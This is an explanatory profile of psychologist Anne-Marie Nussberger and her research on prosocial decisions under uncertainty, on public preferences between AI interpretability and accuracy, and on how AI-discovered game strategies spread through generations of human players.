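# Anne-Marie Nussberger: career and research on how people respond to AI

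## Who is Anne-Marie Nussberger, and how did she come to study AI?

Anne-Marie Nussberger is a psychologist who studies how people respond to artificial intelligence (AI). She works at the Center for Humans and Machines, part of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Her most prominent work on AI concerns interpretability, which is how well a person can understand why an AI system reaches its decisions. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger, Luo and colleagues asked members of the public how much they value interpretability and whether they would give it up for accuracy. She has since worked on machine culture, which is culture that machines pass on or produce, and on what happens to online research when participants let a large language model (LLM) answer for them. LLMs, such as GPT, are AI systems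 that are trained on large amounts of text and can write and converse.

Before Nussberger studied AI, she studied how people make moral and social decisions, specifically when they help strangers and what they treat as an excuse not to. She has done nearly all of her research, both then and now, with other researchers.

### Education and posts

Nussberger first chose European Studies, in Maastricht. In an interview for *This is us* (2024), the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's series of staff portraits, she recalled deciding after six months that the course was far too broad for her. She then found psychology at Heidelberg too narrow and too clinical, so she took up economics alongside it. Behavioural economics, where the two subjects overlap, held her interest. It studies how people actually choose when money, risk and other people are involved.

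Anne-Marie Nussberger took a BSc in psychology (2010–2014) and a BSc in economics (2011–2015) at Heidelberg. Her economics thesis was already an empirical study of moral behaviour, on how intention affects whether people act consistently with their past behaviour or compensate for it. She then moved to Oxford's Department of Experimental Psychology for an MSc in psychological research (2015–2016) and a doctorate (2016–2021). Molly Crockett, Nadira Faber and Geoff Bird supervised her doctoral thesis, *Social Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. The dates come from her staff page at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Nussberger, Anne-Marie*.

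Of the three, Crockett influenced Nussberger the longest. Crockett co-supervised Nussberger's master's thesis as well as the doctorate, and the two were still publishing together in 2026. *Molly Crockett*, a short biography on the science website Edge, lists a neuroscience degree, a Cambridge doctorate in experimental psychology, postdoctoral work with economists and neuroscientists, and posts at Oxford and then Yale. Crockett has since moved to Princeton.

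Nussberger joined the Center for Humans and Machines in June 2021 as a postdoctoral fellow under its director, Iyad Rahwan. In July 2026 her staff page listed her as an "Associate Research Scientist", but the CV on the same page still listed the fellowship as current. The title is presumably the newer entry.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Nussberger's master's thesis, *Opposing Effects of Outcome and Impact Uncertainty on Prosocial Behaviour*, is on the same subject as her first major paper, *Uncertainty about the impact of social decisions increases prosocial behavior* (Kappes, Nussberger and colleagues, 2018). Prosocial behaviour means acting to benefit others, often at a cost to oneself. Earlier experiments had found less of it under uncertainty, because people who cannot be sure that a selfish act will hurt anybody can tell themselves that it probably won't. The 2018 paper argued that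 those experiments had examined only one of two kinds of uncertainty. Andreas Kappes and Crockett conceived the research. Nussberger designed the studies with them, collected the data with Kappes, and shares first authorship with him.

The paper distinguishes outcome uncertainty, which is not knowing whether a decision will lead to a particular outcome, from impact uncertainty, which is not knowing how much that outcome would affect another person's well-being.

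Someone with flu who is deciding whether to go to work faces two kinds of uncertainty. She does not know whether she would infect a colleague, which is outcome uncertainty. She can comfortably guess that nobody will catch anything, so she goes in. She also does not know how ill an infected colleague would become, which is impact uncertainty. A young colleague might barely suffer but an older one might suffer badly, and thinking of the older one makes her more likely to stay at home. In decision theory, outcome uncertainty is about the state of the world, and impact uncertainty is about another person's utility in that state. Laypeople grasp the difference easily. When 70 of them sorted six everyday examples into the two kinds, at least 94% got each one right.

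For the main experiment, the team recruited 833 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online panel where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Such panels, which also include Prolific, supply large samples quickly, but the researchers never meet the participants.

Participants played a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money they and another player, the receiver, each get. Option A gave the participant 100 cents and the receiver 10. Option B gave each of them 85. The generous option, B, cost the participant 15 cents and gained the receiver 75.

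To create outcome uncertainty, the researchers hid the receiver's payoffs from some participants. A virtual coin flip determined whether the receiver would get 10 cents from option A and 85 from option B, or the reverse. Participants could find out which for free before choosing.

To create impact uncertainty, the researchers varied what participants learned about the receiver's income. Some read that the receiver was near the bottom of the income scale, others that the receiver was near the top, and others that the receiver might be at either end or in the middle. A control group read nothing about income. The researchers reasoned that people who exploit uncertainty should assume a receiver of uncertain income is rich and keep the money, while people who err on the side of caution should behave as if the receiver were poor.

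Participants who did not know the receiver's income behaved as if the receiver were poor. They were more generous than participants facing a rich receiver (Cramér's V = .19) and the control group (V = .12), and did not differ significantly from those facing a poor receiver. Cramér's V measures how strongly two categories are associated, from 0 to 1, and .1 counts as small. Outcome uncertainty had a much larger effect in the opposite direction, reducing generosity by 0.81 standard deviations (d = 0.81), where 0.8 counts as large. The paper also reports d = 0.38 for the income information, but that figure covers all four conditions, including the unsurprising gap between rich and poor receivers, so the V of .12 is a better guide to the effect of impact uncertainty.

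The scoring affects how to interpret the larger effect. In the hidden version, participants counted as prosocial only if they looked up the payoffs and then chose the generous option. More than 90% of those who looked and found that their own gain came at the receiver's expense chose generously, so almost all of the drop came from people who did not look.

A second study, with 1,320 people on Prolific, replicated both results. Participants knew that the researchers had picked one high-income, one middle-income and one low-income receiver and would pair each participant with one of them at random, so they could not assume that most people on the panel were poor. About a third chose generously when the payoffs were hidden, compared with more than two thirds when they were visible. The effect of impact uncertainty, compared with the control group, shrank to V = .08.

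Kappes and colleagues then tried to explain the effect away:

- **Social norms (742 people).** Participants earned a bonus for guessing how other participants would judge each choice. They rated selfishness as more acceptable when the payoffs were hidden, and as less acceptable towards a receiver of unknown income than towards a rich one.
- **Mentioning poverty (807 people).** Everyone read that some panel members are poor. A 50% chance that the receiver was poor still raised generosity (V = .12), but a 10% chance made no significant difference.
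- **Any uncertainty at all (862 people).** Not knowing whether the receiver was an extrovert changed nothing: 73% chose generously, against 69% to 72% in the other groups.
- **Illness (903 people).** Participants imagined coming back from a safari with a contagious "African Flu" while an important project waited at the office. Those who read that their co-workers might be either robust or vulnerable were readier to stay at home than those who read nothing about it, and about as ready as those who read that most were vulnerable.
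- **Wording (468 people).** Telling participants only that the researchers would draw their receiver from three income levels had no effect. Generosity rose when one more sentence spelled out that this receiver might be rich, poor or in between.

Kappes and colleagues took the last result as a sign that people avoid thinking about the harm they might do until something makes them. It also means that the effect depends on one sentence of the instructions. In the four money experiments that compared impact uncertainty with a control group, the effect was always in the predicted direction but never highly significant, with p-values between .01 and .04. The finding that outcome uncertainty makes people less considerate is much firmer and agrees with earlier research. Health officials may get more considerate behaviour if they highlight uncertainty about how badly a disease would hit others instead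 of uncertainty about whether it will strike at all, but this suggestion rests on the smaller effect and on a hypothetical scenario.

### Helping, gratitude and honesty

Several later papers are also about what leads people to treat others well. Helping can be dangerous for the helper, as when a medical volunteer works among infectious patients. In *When Helping is Risky*, Gross, Faber and colleagues (2021) found that tolerance for risk and concern for others each predicted such helping, and that the two were unrelated. The drug methylphenidate (Ritalin) increased this kind of helping by making people more willing to take risks, with no sign of a change in their concern for others.

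Methylphenidate also appears in her most recent work outside AI. In *Beyond attention*, Kappes, Cohn and colleagues (2026) had 151 healthy adults roll a die in private and report the results for money. They estimated that people misreported 22% of rolls on a placebo and 6% on methylphenidate. Each group had only about fifty people.

*Payment in challenge studies* (Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues, 2020) raised the question of what society owes to people who take risks for others. It reported a survey about research that deliberately infects healthy volunteers, usually to test vaccines. The British public wanted volunteers to earn roughly three times the minimum wage and to receive money for the risk itself, whereas 37% of the experts thought risk should not count towards payment.

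Zhou, Nussberger and Yu (2022) ran three studies with American and Chinese participants for *Gratitude Is Morally Sensitive*. Participants felt less grateful for help that wronged somebody else, such as a medical appointment obtained by cancelling another patient's. They also felt less grateful for help that was morally acceptable but came from an immoral person.

Nussberger was one of many contributors to the largest of these projects, *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023). Forty-five teams each designed their own experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and 18,123 people took part through Prolific. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral (d of about −0.09), but the true effect varied widely between designs, with a standard deviation about twice the size of the average. This variation is a reason to be cautious about any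 single experiment, including the dictator games of 2018.

The competition project is also an example of preregistration. To preregister a study, researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. They can still run other analyses afterwards, but readers can tell which ones they planned before seeing the results.

### The Center for Humans and Machines and the turn to AI

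Researchers at the Center draw on social psychology, behavioural economics and cultural evolution, the study of how values, traditions and knowledge pass between people and change in the process. In her 2024 interview with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Nussberger described part of the work as testing whether classic findings about human decisions also apply to the decisions intelligent machines make and the decisions people make about those machines. The researchers then try to anticipate how people and machines might change each other over time.

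Her own example was the apology. Can a system like GPT write one as convincing as a person's? Do recipients care who wrote it? And will people value apologies less if machines can produce good ones on demand? Experiments of the sort she learned at Oxford can address the first two questions. The third is about cultural evolution, and a single experiment is unlikely to answer it.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Publications*, which records the Center's research, shows her closest collaborators. She shares first authorship with Levin Brinkmann and Thomas Eisenmann on a 2026 paper about strategies that AI discovers and people pass on. Raluca Rilla, Tobias Werner and Hiromu Yakura contributed equally with her to another 2026 paper on LLM pollution, which occurs when online studies are distorted because participants use LLMs or expect that others do. Rahwan co-authored both papers.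 She has also worked with Nils Köbis and others to study what people expect of themselves and of others when AI helps write messages.

Nussberger was interested in AI before she took her job in Berlin. She told the institute that towards the end of her doctorate she broadened her idea of "social" to include dealings between people and machines. The interpretability study supports this, since she and her colleagues collected their first data in April 2019, more than two years before she joined the Center. They had ethics approval from Yale, where Crockett then worked. The other two authors were Lan Luo, from Columbia's business school, and L. Elisa Celis, from Yale's statistics and data science department. The study used familiar methods: short written scenarios, participants from Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and preregistration for the two surveys that tested whether the first results held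 in representative American and British samples. The paper came out in October 2022 and listed the Center as Nussberger's affiliation.

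## Do people want AI they can understand, or AI that is accurate?

A simple AI system, such as a basic statistical model, might predict a patient's health from age, weight and gender, and a doctor could explain the prediction in a sentence. A deep learning system, which learns patterns from large amounts of data, might combine hundreds of variables in ways that even its engineers cannot trace. By the late 2010s, doctors, executives and lawmakers were arguing about whether greater accuracy was worth losing the explanation, but researchers knew little about what the public thought.

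Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies on this question between April 2019 and August 2021, with 2,475 participants in the US and the UK. They expected two features of a decision to matter: its stakes (how much it affects people's welfare) and scarcity (whether the AI is handing out something in short supply).

In one of their scenarios, an AI decides who gets a flu vaccine. The stakes depend on whether the flu is mild or deadly, and the scarcity depends on whether the vaccine is abundant or very limited. The two vary independently, which makes four versions of the scenario. In one version, the flu is deadly but there is enough vaccine for everybody, so the stakes are high and scarcity is low.

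### How much people value an explanation

In Study 1A, 170 people from Mechanical Turk each read about twenty real uses of AI and rated how important it was that the AI be "explainable", even if it performed accurately. The instructions defined this as being able to explain the AI's decision in non-technical terms. Half of the participants read about AIs that made decisions and half about AIs that only advised a person, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Ratings varied widely by application, with a median of 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures.

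Studies 1B and 1C repeated the exercise with 258 people in the US and 246 in the UK, in samples that matched each country's population on age, gender and ethnicity. The question now used the word "understandable". The average ratings were 3.70 in the US and 3.68 in the UK, where 3 meant "moderately important". In both countries, high-stakes applications scored about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes ones, and applications that allocated something scarce scored nearly 0.6 points higher than the rest. But almost every application that involved scarcity also involved high stakes, so these studies could not separate the effects of the two.

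In Study 2, the researchers could separate the effects of stakes and scarcity because they varied both within the same scenario. Eighty-four participants rated all four versions of each of five scenarios: allocating vaccine, sending first responders after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and choosing which standby passengers get on a flight. High stakes raised the importance of interpretability by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49 (the paper gives d = 0.33 and 0.19). Neither effect depended on the other, so people wanted an explanation more when vaccine was scarce, even if the flu was mild.

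Earlier research on human decisions suggests that scarcity matters because people who might lose out want to check that the procedure was fair. Nussberger and colleagues cite a Covid-19 vaccine allocation that put administrators ahead of frontline healthcare workers. Officials excused it by blaming a "very complex algorithm", which was actually a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

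### What happens when an explanation costs accuracy

In the earlier studies, participants had assumed that the AI was accurate. In Study 3A, 261 Americans rated the importance of interpretability separately for AIs that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. They cared slightly less about it when the AI was more accurate, but they still cared at every level, with average ratings never below 3.72.

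In Studies 3B and 3C, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". On average, they preferred accuracy. The researchers scored the midpoint as zero and a preference for accuracy as negative. The 112 participants in 3B averaged −0.36, and the 1,344 in 3C, who matched the US population on age, gender and race, averaged −0.32.

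Participants preferred accuracy more strongly when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same conditions that had made them value interpretability most. Both results can be true if high stakes raise the value of both but raise the value of accuracy more. In the earlier studies, participants could ask for as much explanation as they liked without giving up accuracy. On the slider, more explanation meant fewer correct decisions. If the flu is deadly and there are few doses, people have more reason to want an explanation, but even more reason to want the right decision, because an explanation does not help someone who dies for lack of a vaccine.

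Nussberger and colleagues think this preference is risky. They borrow the term "intellectual debt" from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who uses it for answers that people get without understanding why they are right. Doctors may prescribe a drug for years without knowing how it works before a patient takes it with another drug and suffers a side effect that nobody could have predicted. AI systems can interact in the same way. A hospital might use one AI to diagnose patients and another to decide who gets a scarce treatment, and an error in the first could carry over into the second without anyone noticing. Participants were most willing to take on intellectual debt where an unexpected failure would do the most harm.

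### How firm is the result?

The evidence that people generally prefer accuracy is stronger than the evidence that stakes and scarcity strengthen this preference. In 3B, each participant saw all four versions of each scenario, so the differences were obvious. In 3C, each participant saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, and the effects shrank to d = 0.06 and d = 0.03, which the researchers called "extremely small". The instructions in 3C still mentioned that stakes and scarcity could be high or low. When the researchers removed this mention in a supplementary study, the effect of stakes remained significant but the effect of scarcity did not (p = .136). People seem to respond to scarcity mainly when something prompts them to compare high and low levels of it.

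The published d values also look too low for the paper's own coefficients. In Study 3C, high stakes moved the average answer by 0.28 on a slider where answers had a standard deviation of about 1.4. The usual formula gives a d of about 0.2 for that effect and about 0.1 for the effect of scarcity. In Study 2, a gap of 0.85 points on a five-point scale should give a d of at least 0.4. The effects on the trade-off are small by either calculation, but they may be somewhat larger than reported. Study 1A has a similar problem, as its figures for stakes are labelled "odds ratios" but add up as the logarithms of odds ratios would.

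Another statistical weakness is that the tests comparing average answers with the midpoint treat every rating as independent, although each participant gave five ratings in 3C and twenty in 3B. This makes the averages look more certain than they are, but it does not overturn them. Even if all of a person's answers carried no more information than a single answer, the average in 3C would still be more than eight standard errors from zero, and the average in 3B about 2.7. The analyses of stakes and scarcity did allow for differences between participants.

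The design of the slider is a more serious concern. One end of the scale described an AI that is "not at all accurate", which would be useless however well anyone could explain it. In practice, a hospital is more likely to compare a system that is right 90% of the time with a clearer one that is right 87% of the time, and the slider cannot show which one people would prefer. The average answer was also only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many participants must have leaned towards interpretability or stayed near the middle.

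Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may also have inflated the value people put on accuracy, because they explained it in terms of "mistakes" (the more accurate the AI, the fewer it makes). They add that they measured attitudes, in two countries, before most people had any chance to choose between such systems.

### Is the trade-off real?

Participants in studies 3B and 3C read that a more accurate AI is often less explainable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called it a myth that accuracy and explainability necessarily conflict. She argued that when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as a person's age or number of past offences, simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones.

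One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. She reports that a model with three rules, using only age and past crimes, is equally accurate. The complexity may reduce accuracy in practice, because if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

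She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the best and worst algorithms differed by at most 1%. The researchers improved accuracy much more by using models they could understand, because they could find errors in the data, correct them and try again.

Rudin's case is weaker for images. She accepts that deep learning has brought large gains there, although she thinks engineers can build some interpretability into those systems too. She allowed that some high-stakes decisions might require a system nobody can understand, but said she had not yet come across one. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) argued that the trade-off "is not fundamental" and arises because engineers treat prediction and explanation as separate goals.

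Nussberger and colleagues concede much of this. They write that interpretability reduces accuracy "sometimes (but not always)", and cite researchers who dispute that the two conflict. Their finding about which one people would give up still stands, but it applies only where people have to choose. A company could misuse it by telling the public that they prefer accuracy anyway, when a simple model would have given them both. Rudin notes that companies have a reason to do this, since it is hard to charge for a model with three rules.

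### What people chose when the options were realistic

Two citizens' juries avoided the slider's extreme ends. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes how 36 members of the public in Manchester and Coventry spent five days in February 2019 hearing experts and debating. They then voted on which of three systems to use in each of four situations.

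| Situation | A: less accurate than human experts, full explanation | B: as accurate as experts, partial explanation | C: more accurate than experts, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The medical votes are consistent with the 2022 study. The stakes are high, donor kidneys are scarce, and nearly everyone chose accuracy. One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won".

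The stakes are also high in criminal justice, yet system A, the least accurate, got the most votes, so high stakes alone cannot explain when people give up interpretability. The jurors' reasons suggest that the choice depends on what an explanation is for. A stroke patient needs treatment and rarely asks how the doctor reached the diagnosis. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender can use one to change their behavior or challenge the decision. Jurors also suspected that data about offenders and job applicants contained more human bias than medical data, and they thought people could find and correct that bias more easily in a system they understood.

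Nussberger and colleagues could not have found this pattern because none of their five trade-off scenarios involved criminal justice. Parole would have been an obvious scenario to test, since it had received the highest possible median rating in Study 1A.

The juries were small and heard slightly uneven evidence. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, but the witnesses on recruitment and justice were people who would use the systems rather than be assessed by them. Van der Veer and colleagues also say that they assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and that simple medical models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones.

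A larger experiment also found that people favour accuracy more in medicine than in other fields. For *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off* (2025), Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to choose a system as if they were responsible for using it in medicine, hiring, finance or law. Having to justify the decision did not change which system they chose, and neither did describing a system by its error rate instead of its accuracy rate. The error-rate finding makes it a little less likely that the word "mistakes" produced the 2022 result, although the experiment did not test a different definition of accuracy.

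Finance professionals who work with AI, interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), regarded accuracy as a condition for using a system at all. But accuracy became secondary where the permitted models were already stable and predictable.

All of this evidence comes from what people say they want. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) looked at what they do when an explanation is available. Participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with help from an AI that predicted who would repay. About 80% chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

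The difference was larger among participants whose bonus depended on repayment. They were keener to see the prediction and more likely to avoid the explanation, which might have revealed that the AI marked down women or non-white borrowers. Participants avoided the explanation less when Chan hid the borrowers' demographics or presented the explanation as purely financial. Chan considers this consistent with willful ignorance. The behavior also resembles what Kappes, Nussberger and colleagues reported in 2018 from dictator games, in which many participants did not look up the other player's hidden payoffs, although looking was free.

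Chan's second experiment found a less selfish reason for neglecting explanations. An AI had labelled a borrower high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants then learned that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. An explanation was now more useful, because participants could disregard the label if it was based on the gap. Yet they offered 25.6% less for the explanation than before. They offered more only after someone had explained this reasoning to them.

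### Have large language models changed attitudes?

The last data for the 2022 paper date from August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and LLMs came into wide use. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, reports a survey of 4,010 adults in Britain that was under way when ChatGPT was released. People said that understanding AI decisions was important even if it made the system less accurate, which seems to contradict Nussberger and colleagues. But the survey, unlike the slider, let people avoid the trade-off by choosing a human. The most common answer, which 31% chose, was that humans should make the final decisions and be able to explain them.

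The second survey, reported in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), covered 3,513 UK residents in late 2024, 40% of whom had already used an LLM. Worry about some uses of AI had grown; for example, the share of people concerned about AI that assesses welfare claims had risen from 44% to 59%. Of those surveyed, 61% said they would be more comfortable if they had information about how an AI had reached a decision about them. On public services, researchers writing in Global Government Forum's *License to build* say the public values AI decisions that can be explained to humans above extra accuracy.

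*Position* (2026), which argues that AI should reason more as people do, reports a more recent survey whose results look closer to those from 2022. Most participants called accuracy essential, and more than half rated easy-to-understand explanations as essential or very desirable. Participants wanted both accuracy and explanations more when the stakes were high. None of these surveys used the 2022 slider, so they cannot show whether people would now give up more or less accuracy for an explanation.

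More than half of the participants in the *Position* survey also wanted explanations that were truthful about how the AI had decided. LLMs make this part of the question harder because they can give a plain-language reason for almost any answer, and that reason may sound convincing even when it isn't the real one. Rudin had raised the same problem with older systems, whose explanations often came from a second model that imitated the first and could give the wrong reasons for a correct prediction.

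## Can people learn strategies from machines and pass them on?

People can use an AI system's answers without understanding them, but a machine's discovery can outlast the machine only if people learn it and teach it to others. *Machine Culture* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2023), by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, sets out a framework for studying how machines affect what people learn from each other. Nussberger was one of its fifteen authors and one of the seven who contributed equally. The article presents an argument and a research agenda, and reports no new experiment.

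### How machines change culture

The article defines culture as information that people acquire from others and that can affect how they behave. Culture evolves through variation, transmission and selection. Variation means that different versions of a practice exist, such as several ways to open a board game. Transmission means that people pass a practice on to others, often with errors. Selection means that people adopt some versions more than others, perhaps because those versions are more useful or more popular. Chance also plays a part, since a technique that few people know can die out if nobody happens to copy it.

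The printing press transformed transmission. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that intelligent machines are changing variation, transmission and selection all at once.

Machines add variation by finding things that people have not tried. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. One of its moves was so unusual that the program estimated only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human playing it. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. People cannot practise on that scale, so they mostly start from what earlier players worked out, which narrows what they try. LLMs, by contrast, mainly learn to reproduce what people have written, although they can combine ideas from fields or languages that people rarely connect.

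Chatbots change how knowledge is passed on because they can store it, as a book does, and answer questions about it, as a teacher would. Researchers have used LLMs to help revive languages close to extinction. But chatbots may also pass on biases in their training data, such as assumptions about the gender of nurses and doctors. LLMs work poorly for languages and communities with little training data, so people from those communities could gradually lose what is distinctive about their writing if they let an LLM edit it.

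Recommender systems, which choose what a website's users see, change selection. If two people like the same films and music, the system may recommend a book that one enjoyed to the other. Companies usually design these systems to keep people engaged, which can favour threatening or morally outraged posts. People who see a lot of outrage may come to believe that others approve of it. Companies could instead promote posts that increase trust between opposing groups. People also select how machines behave, for instance by rating a chatbot's answers during training, which may push chatbots towards pleasing their users.

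The article also describes two larger, opposing risks. If a few AI models dominate and later models learn from their output, culture could become more uniform. Models that train repeatedly on machine-made material can lose most of their variety, which researchers call model collapse. If everyone instead has a personalised model that confirms what they already believe, people could lose the shared picture of the world they need to talk to each other. Brinkmann and colleagues do not estimate how likely either outcome is, and they list measuring the cultural influence of machines as one of the field's open problems.

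### A game in which early losses pay off

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested a part of this framework with 1,155 people from Prolific. Nussberger and her co-authors proposed three conditions under which a machine's strategy can lastingly change how people solve problems:

- People rarely find the strategy on their own.
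- People can learn it and teach it to others.
- People can see that it works better.

AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, does not meet the condition that people can learn its strategy. It predicts these shapes far better than people do, but scientists have not yet gained new intuitions from it that they could use on their own.

Participants played a game on a network of 12 nodes and 30 links. They had ten moves, and each link was worth −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points. They could see only the links leading out of nodes they had already visited. A cautious player could soon find 200-point links and use them for all ten moves, earning at most 2,000 points. Players could reach the 400-point links only by accepting at least three losses of 50, which left at most seven moves and made the best possible score 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

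| Points after move | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding losses | 200 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Taking three losses first | −50 | −150 | 650 | 1,050 | 1,450 | 2,650 |

After three moves, the better strategy is 750 points behind, and it does not pull ahead until the seventh move. Nothing on the screen shows where the losses lead. A player who accepts one or two losses and then gives up loses those points without ever seeing a 400-point link.

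The AI players used deep Q-learning, a method in which a neural network learns by trial and error how much each move is worth. It counts the points a move earns immediately plus 99% of the estimated value of the best move after it. So once the algorithm has found the 400-point links, its estimates rise for the losing moves that lead to them. The algorithm had no better view of the network than the participants did and, like them, it learned the cautious strategy first. Its advantage was that it practiced more, training on 1,000 networks in about five minutes, while the first participants completed six.

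The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen groups contained only people. In each of the other fifteen, three of the eight first-generation players were AI, and all later players were people.

From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. Participants knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. They watched the chosen player's moves on a network, repeated them, and then tried the same network alone. After four rounds, they solved four new networks by themselves, and the next generation could learn from those solutions. No participant saw the same network twice across these stages, so they had to learn the general strategy of taking losses early rather than memorise a path.

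### What the groups learned, and what some of them lost

Of the 600 people in the groups without AI, one discovered the best strategy, and four people in the next generation learned it. In nine of the fifteen groups that began with AI, at least one person in every later generation used the strategy successfully. It spread because people looked for high scores, and about 87% chose to learn from the best-scoring player available. In the generation that could learn directly from the machines, 90% chose a machine. By the last generation, every participant in these groups had a chain of teachers that led back to a machine.

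Many participants also understood the strategy. Asked to describe it, 30% to 50% of those in each later generation of the AI groups mentioned accepting losses on purpose. The next generation never saw these descriptions, so participants passed the strategy on through demonstrations alone. Almost nobody in the other groups mentioned accepting losses, and one participant in those groups wrote that "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all".

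The researchers counted the strategy as having lasted in a group if the group's best player averaged more than 2,000 points, even if most of the others played cautiously. Statistical estimates in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, imply that people who could learn directly from the machines averaged about 1,887 points, against 1,482 in the same generation of the human-only groups. Three generations later, the averages were about 1,815 and 1,586. The lead shrank from 405 points to 229, more because the human-only groups improved than because the AI groups got worse.

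In the remaining six AI groups, at least one person learned the strategy from the machines, but nobody in the last generation used it successfully. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this to chance and copying errors in small groups. Copying errors were probably the larger problem. Even if only one person in a generation knew the strategy, on average about five of the eight learners in the next would have had that person among their five options. But in the last pilot study, only nine of twenty people who could learn the strategy from a demonstration reproduced it without error. If a generation has only one or two good players, the strategy can disappear after a few failed attempts to copy it. A larger population would give it more chances to survive.

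### Did the experiment test the three conditions?

The researchers randomly assigned people to groups and preregistered the main comparisons, so adding the AI players almost certainly caused the higher scores. It is less clear whether the three conditions explain when machines change culture, because the researchers built the task to meet all three.

The team needed ten rounds of pilot studies to design a task whose best strategy was hard to discover but possible to learn. In the first round, nobody found the strategy, and nobody could repeat it after seeing it. In the second, participants got the strategy in writing, but only four out of ten could reproduce it or put it into words. The team then simplified the task until most people could learn the strategy, but some began to find it without help. Hiding the unexplored parts of the network made it harder to discover. The final version also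 left out the roughly 9% of networks on which avoiding losses would have scored better.

The conditions seem to matter, since the strategy did not spread when it was too hard to learn. The amount of tuning also suggests that tasks meeting all three may be uncommon. But the pilots were small and changed several features at once, so they cannot show how much each condition contributes.

The team's published test of what happens without the conditions was a computer simulation with 20 generations of 20 agents. "Human" agents had 10 attempts to find a strategy and used 1% of them on the kind that could lead to the best one, an average of 0.1 useful attempts each. "Machine" agents had up to 100,000 attempts and, in the unbiased version, half of these, or up to 50,000, were useful. If each useful attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a machine agent with all 100,000 attempts would almost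 certainly find the strategy, while about one in 100,000 human agents would. The strategy failed to last when it was difficult to pass on, and did even worse when agents could not tell who was performing well.

These results show that the team's explanation is coherent, but not that people behave like the agents, which always adopted the better strategy once they had learned it.

An earlier experiment at the Center, which did not involve Nussberger, found that real people may resist a better strategy. For *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) recruited 177 people to play a similar game. Players formed chains of eight, and each saw only the previous player's solution before attempting the same network. In half the chains, the second player was an algorithm that was more willing than people to accept early losses. On networks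 where avoiding losses was a mistake, the person right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than would otherwise be expected. The next person's gain was about 13 points and not statistically significant, and after that there was no gain. Participants copied the algorithm's moves less than those of a human with the same score, although they did not know which was which. They also copied human solutions less when these included large losses.

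The 2026 participants could compare five players, practise the moves and apply one simple rule to every network. The algorithm they learned from was also much better than people, whereas the 2022 team had matched theirs to human performance. Any of these differences could explain why the strategy lasted longer. To find out which ones matter, researchers would have to change one at a time, for example by hiding the players' scores from half the groups.

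Another limit is that the experiment provides little evidence about machines as teachers. Participants did not know who was a machine, and the one human discovery also spread to half of the next generation. A person who already knew the trick might have had the same effect as the AI players. The machines contributed the discovery, which was hard for people partly because they had only a few minutes to make it. Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge the time limit, but they also found that people actively avoided the right paths. The odds of a participant taking a path with three losses were about 30% of what random play would produce.

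### Does the same thing happen outside the laboratory?

Eisenmann was optimistic in *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release for the study. He said that people often worry AI will make them dependent, but that machine discoveries they can understand could help them develop and keep new skills. The release goes further and describes the beginning of an "age of machine culture", in which people and machines build on each other's discoveries. The study alone cannot establish this, since it tested people on a game that took most of them about 14 minutes.

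Go is the best-known real case, and the evidence is mixed. The 2023 article cites research showing that professional players' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved suddenly after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began making moves that resembled neither earlier human play nor the machine's, which suggests that they learned something more general than moves to copy.

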